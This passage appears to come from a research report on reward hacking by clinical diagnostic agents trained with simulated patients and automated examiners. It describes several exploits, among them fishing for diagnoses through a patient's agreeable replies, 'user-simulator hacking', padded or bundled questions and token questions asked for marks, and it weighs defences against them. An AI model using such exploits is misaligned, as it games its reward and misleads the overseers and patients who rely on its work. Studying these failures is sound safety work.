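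After training, ResidencyRL's agent missed an essential screening question in 43.5% of the safety cases, down from 65.5%. Part of this drop probably came from better questioning. However, the test patients were generated by the same process as the training patients and the results were scored with the same marking scheme, so the figures aren't enough to tell how much of the drop came from the agent learning about this particular kind of patient.

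If a simulated patient has access to the diagnosis, the agent could find it more quickly by suggesting one disease after another and noticing which suggestion gets the most agreeable reply. The closest clinical example is Hua and colleagues' eyelid case, in which a vague test order returned the result that pointed to the recorded diagnosis. One transcript can't show that the agent learned to order tests this way through training.

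There is little clinical evidence that agents learn such tricks. The clearest documented case comes from agents that carry out software tasks for a simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent learns phrasings that draw extra hints or more favourable replies from the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in two training runs, one at a low temperature, which makes a model's replies more predictable, and one at a high temperature. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned more reward, and earned it sooner, but became worse at the tasks themselves.

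LOGIGEN generates tasks with verifiable results, so checking the outcome exactly does not by itself stop an agent from exploiting the conversation before it. Checking against a recorded diagnosis could allow the same exploitation. Researchers could test this by training two diagnostic agents with simulated patients at different sampling temperatures, then comparing the agents on patients played by a third model. AgentClinic's comparison of patient models doesn't test this, because GPT-4 had not trained with any of those patients.

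### When more questions are better

Long interviews are harder to classify as exploitation than empty praise is. Liévin and colleagues added a penalty starting at 30 turns to stop exhaustive lists of symptoms, but encounters still became longer. Over the first 100 training steps, the median rose from about 18 turns to 23, and the typical range from 13–24 to 16–32. The new median is not extreme, since AMIE's text consultations average about 21 turns.

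On 200 new cases of the ordinary kind, the automated examiner gave much higher marks for history-taking after training.

| Part of the history (marks from 1 to 5) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Social life and habits | 1.31 | 2.64 |
| Exposures | 2.27 | 3.39 |
| Medicines and past illnesses | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Symptoms | 3.85 | 4.34 |

Together, these gains add only about 0.07 to a reward with a maximum of 3, but extra turns carry no penalty before the 30th. The share of cases in which the agent gave a good list of diagnoses rose from 86.4% to 88.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The mark for the overall plan rose more, from 3.98 to 4.52. Some of the extra questions may have helped, but the results don't separate their effect from that of better planning.

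ResidencyRL's history-taking cases hide their decisive facts in these same four parts of the history. An agent that learned to ask a standard question about each part would gain marks for completeness and find some of the hidden facts, but it might not learn to follow up an unexpected answer. Family history is not one of the four, so the agent has less reason to ask about it.

Thoroughness is a skill when the answers are likely enough to change the patient's care to justify the time and effort of asking. Suppose a question would change the plan for one patient in 200, with a benefit of 1 point, so that its average value is 0.005 points. With no penalty for asking, the agent should ask this question and every other one like it, but if the environment deducts 0.03 points per question, as Murphy and Saenz's does, the agent should ask none of them.

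Exhaustive questioning has another drawback that can be absent with a simulated patient. Real people have minor complaints unrelated to the illness that brought them in. If patients have an independent 5% chance of reporting each of 20 irrelevant symptoms, 64% will report at least one, and the doctor must decide whether to investigate it. A simulated patient that denies every symptom missing from its record, as CRAFT-MD's sometimes does, never creates these false leads, so an agent trained with it gets the benefit of a long list of questions without the unnecessary tests that might follow.

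Murphy and Saenz say their environments expose two failures, unnecessary questioning and premature action. A penalty large enough to prevent unnecessary questions can cause an agent to act too soon. Their oracle shows which questions are worth asking under their chosen utilities, but ResidencyRL has no such standard. Its median of 23 turns could therefore be too long for a sore throat and too short for a patient who is hiding symptoms of a heart attack.

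### What each defence blocks

A veto prevents the agent from offsetting an unsafe reply with high marks on other criteria. It does not prevent harmless padding, and it works only if the examiner detects the danger.

Narrow criteria keep style out of clinical marks better, since the examiner call that marks the management plan in ResidencyRL does not receive the conversation. The agent could still exploit a single criterion, for example by asking a token question about work to improve its mark for social history.

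Penalties written during training can catch habits that nobody predicted, but only after those habits have appeared. Nine of the 20 faults in the first counselling run entered the list after step 100, so a single review halfway through would have missed them.

Liévin and colleagues hide the marking scheme, the agent's reasoning and its submissions from the simulated patient, so the patient can't confirm a diagnosis that the agent has submitted or considered privately. But the patient still has to withhold a particular fact, and its evasiveness could become a clue. Wendi's answer, "a blood pressure pill", was vague because the drug's name was the hidden fact. A real patient might give the same answer about a drug unrelated to the problem, so an agent that learned to treat vague answers as clues would often be misled.

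*LOGIGEN* recommends making patients more varied, so that it is harder to learn phrases that work on only one of them. Withholding more information is a less promising way to vary them. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested training with part of the user's reply hidden from the agent, at a fixed level, in a mixture and on a changing schedule. For users who gave little information, none of these methods worked better than training on full replies, perhaps because the hidden parts included facts on which the reward depended. ResidencyRL varies its patients' personalities, knowledge and willingness to cooperate, but Gemini 3.5 Flash plays them all, so an exploit specific to that model could work on every patient.

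A penalty on each turn discourages endless persistence and long lists, but it applies to messages rather than questions. Used alone, it would encourage the agent to ask several questions per message, as the counselling agent learned to do. ResidencyRL's patient answers only the first question in a message, which removes most of the benefit, but its agent still asked several at once after training.

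Human review can catch faults that AI judges share, but reviewers need to see what the agent does after training has changed it. The counselling agent still found ways to exploit its reward model, even though that model had learned from psychologists' preferences. Reviewers also need to see many conversations together, because a single reply that begins with "Okay" gives them no reason to object. They may also disagree about quality. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly even with a shared, calibrated marking scheme.

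Reading transcripts is a weaker defence against exploitation of the simulated patient. A reviewer can see that the patient answered when the agent asked a question for the fifth time, but can't tell whether a real person would have answered or left.
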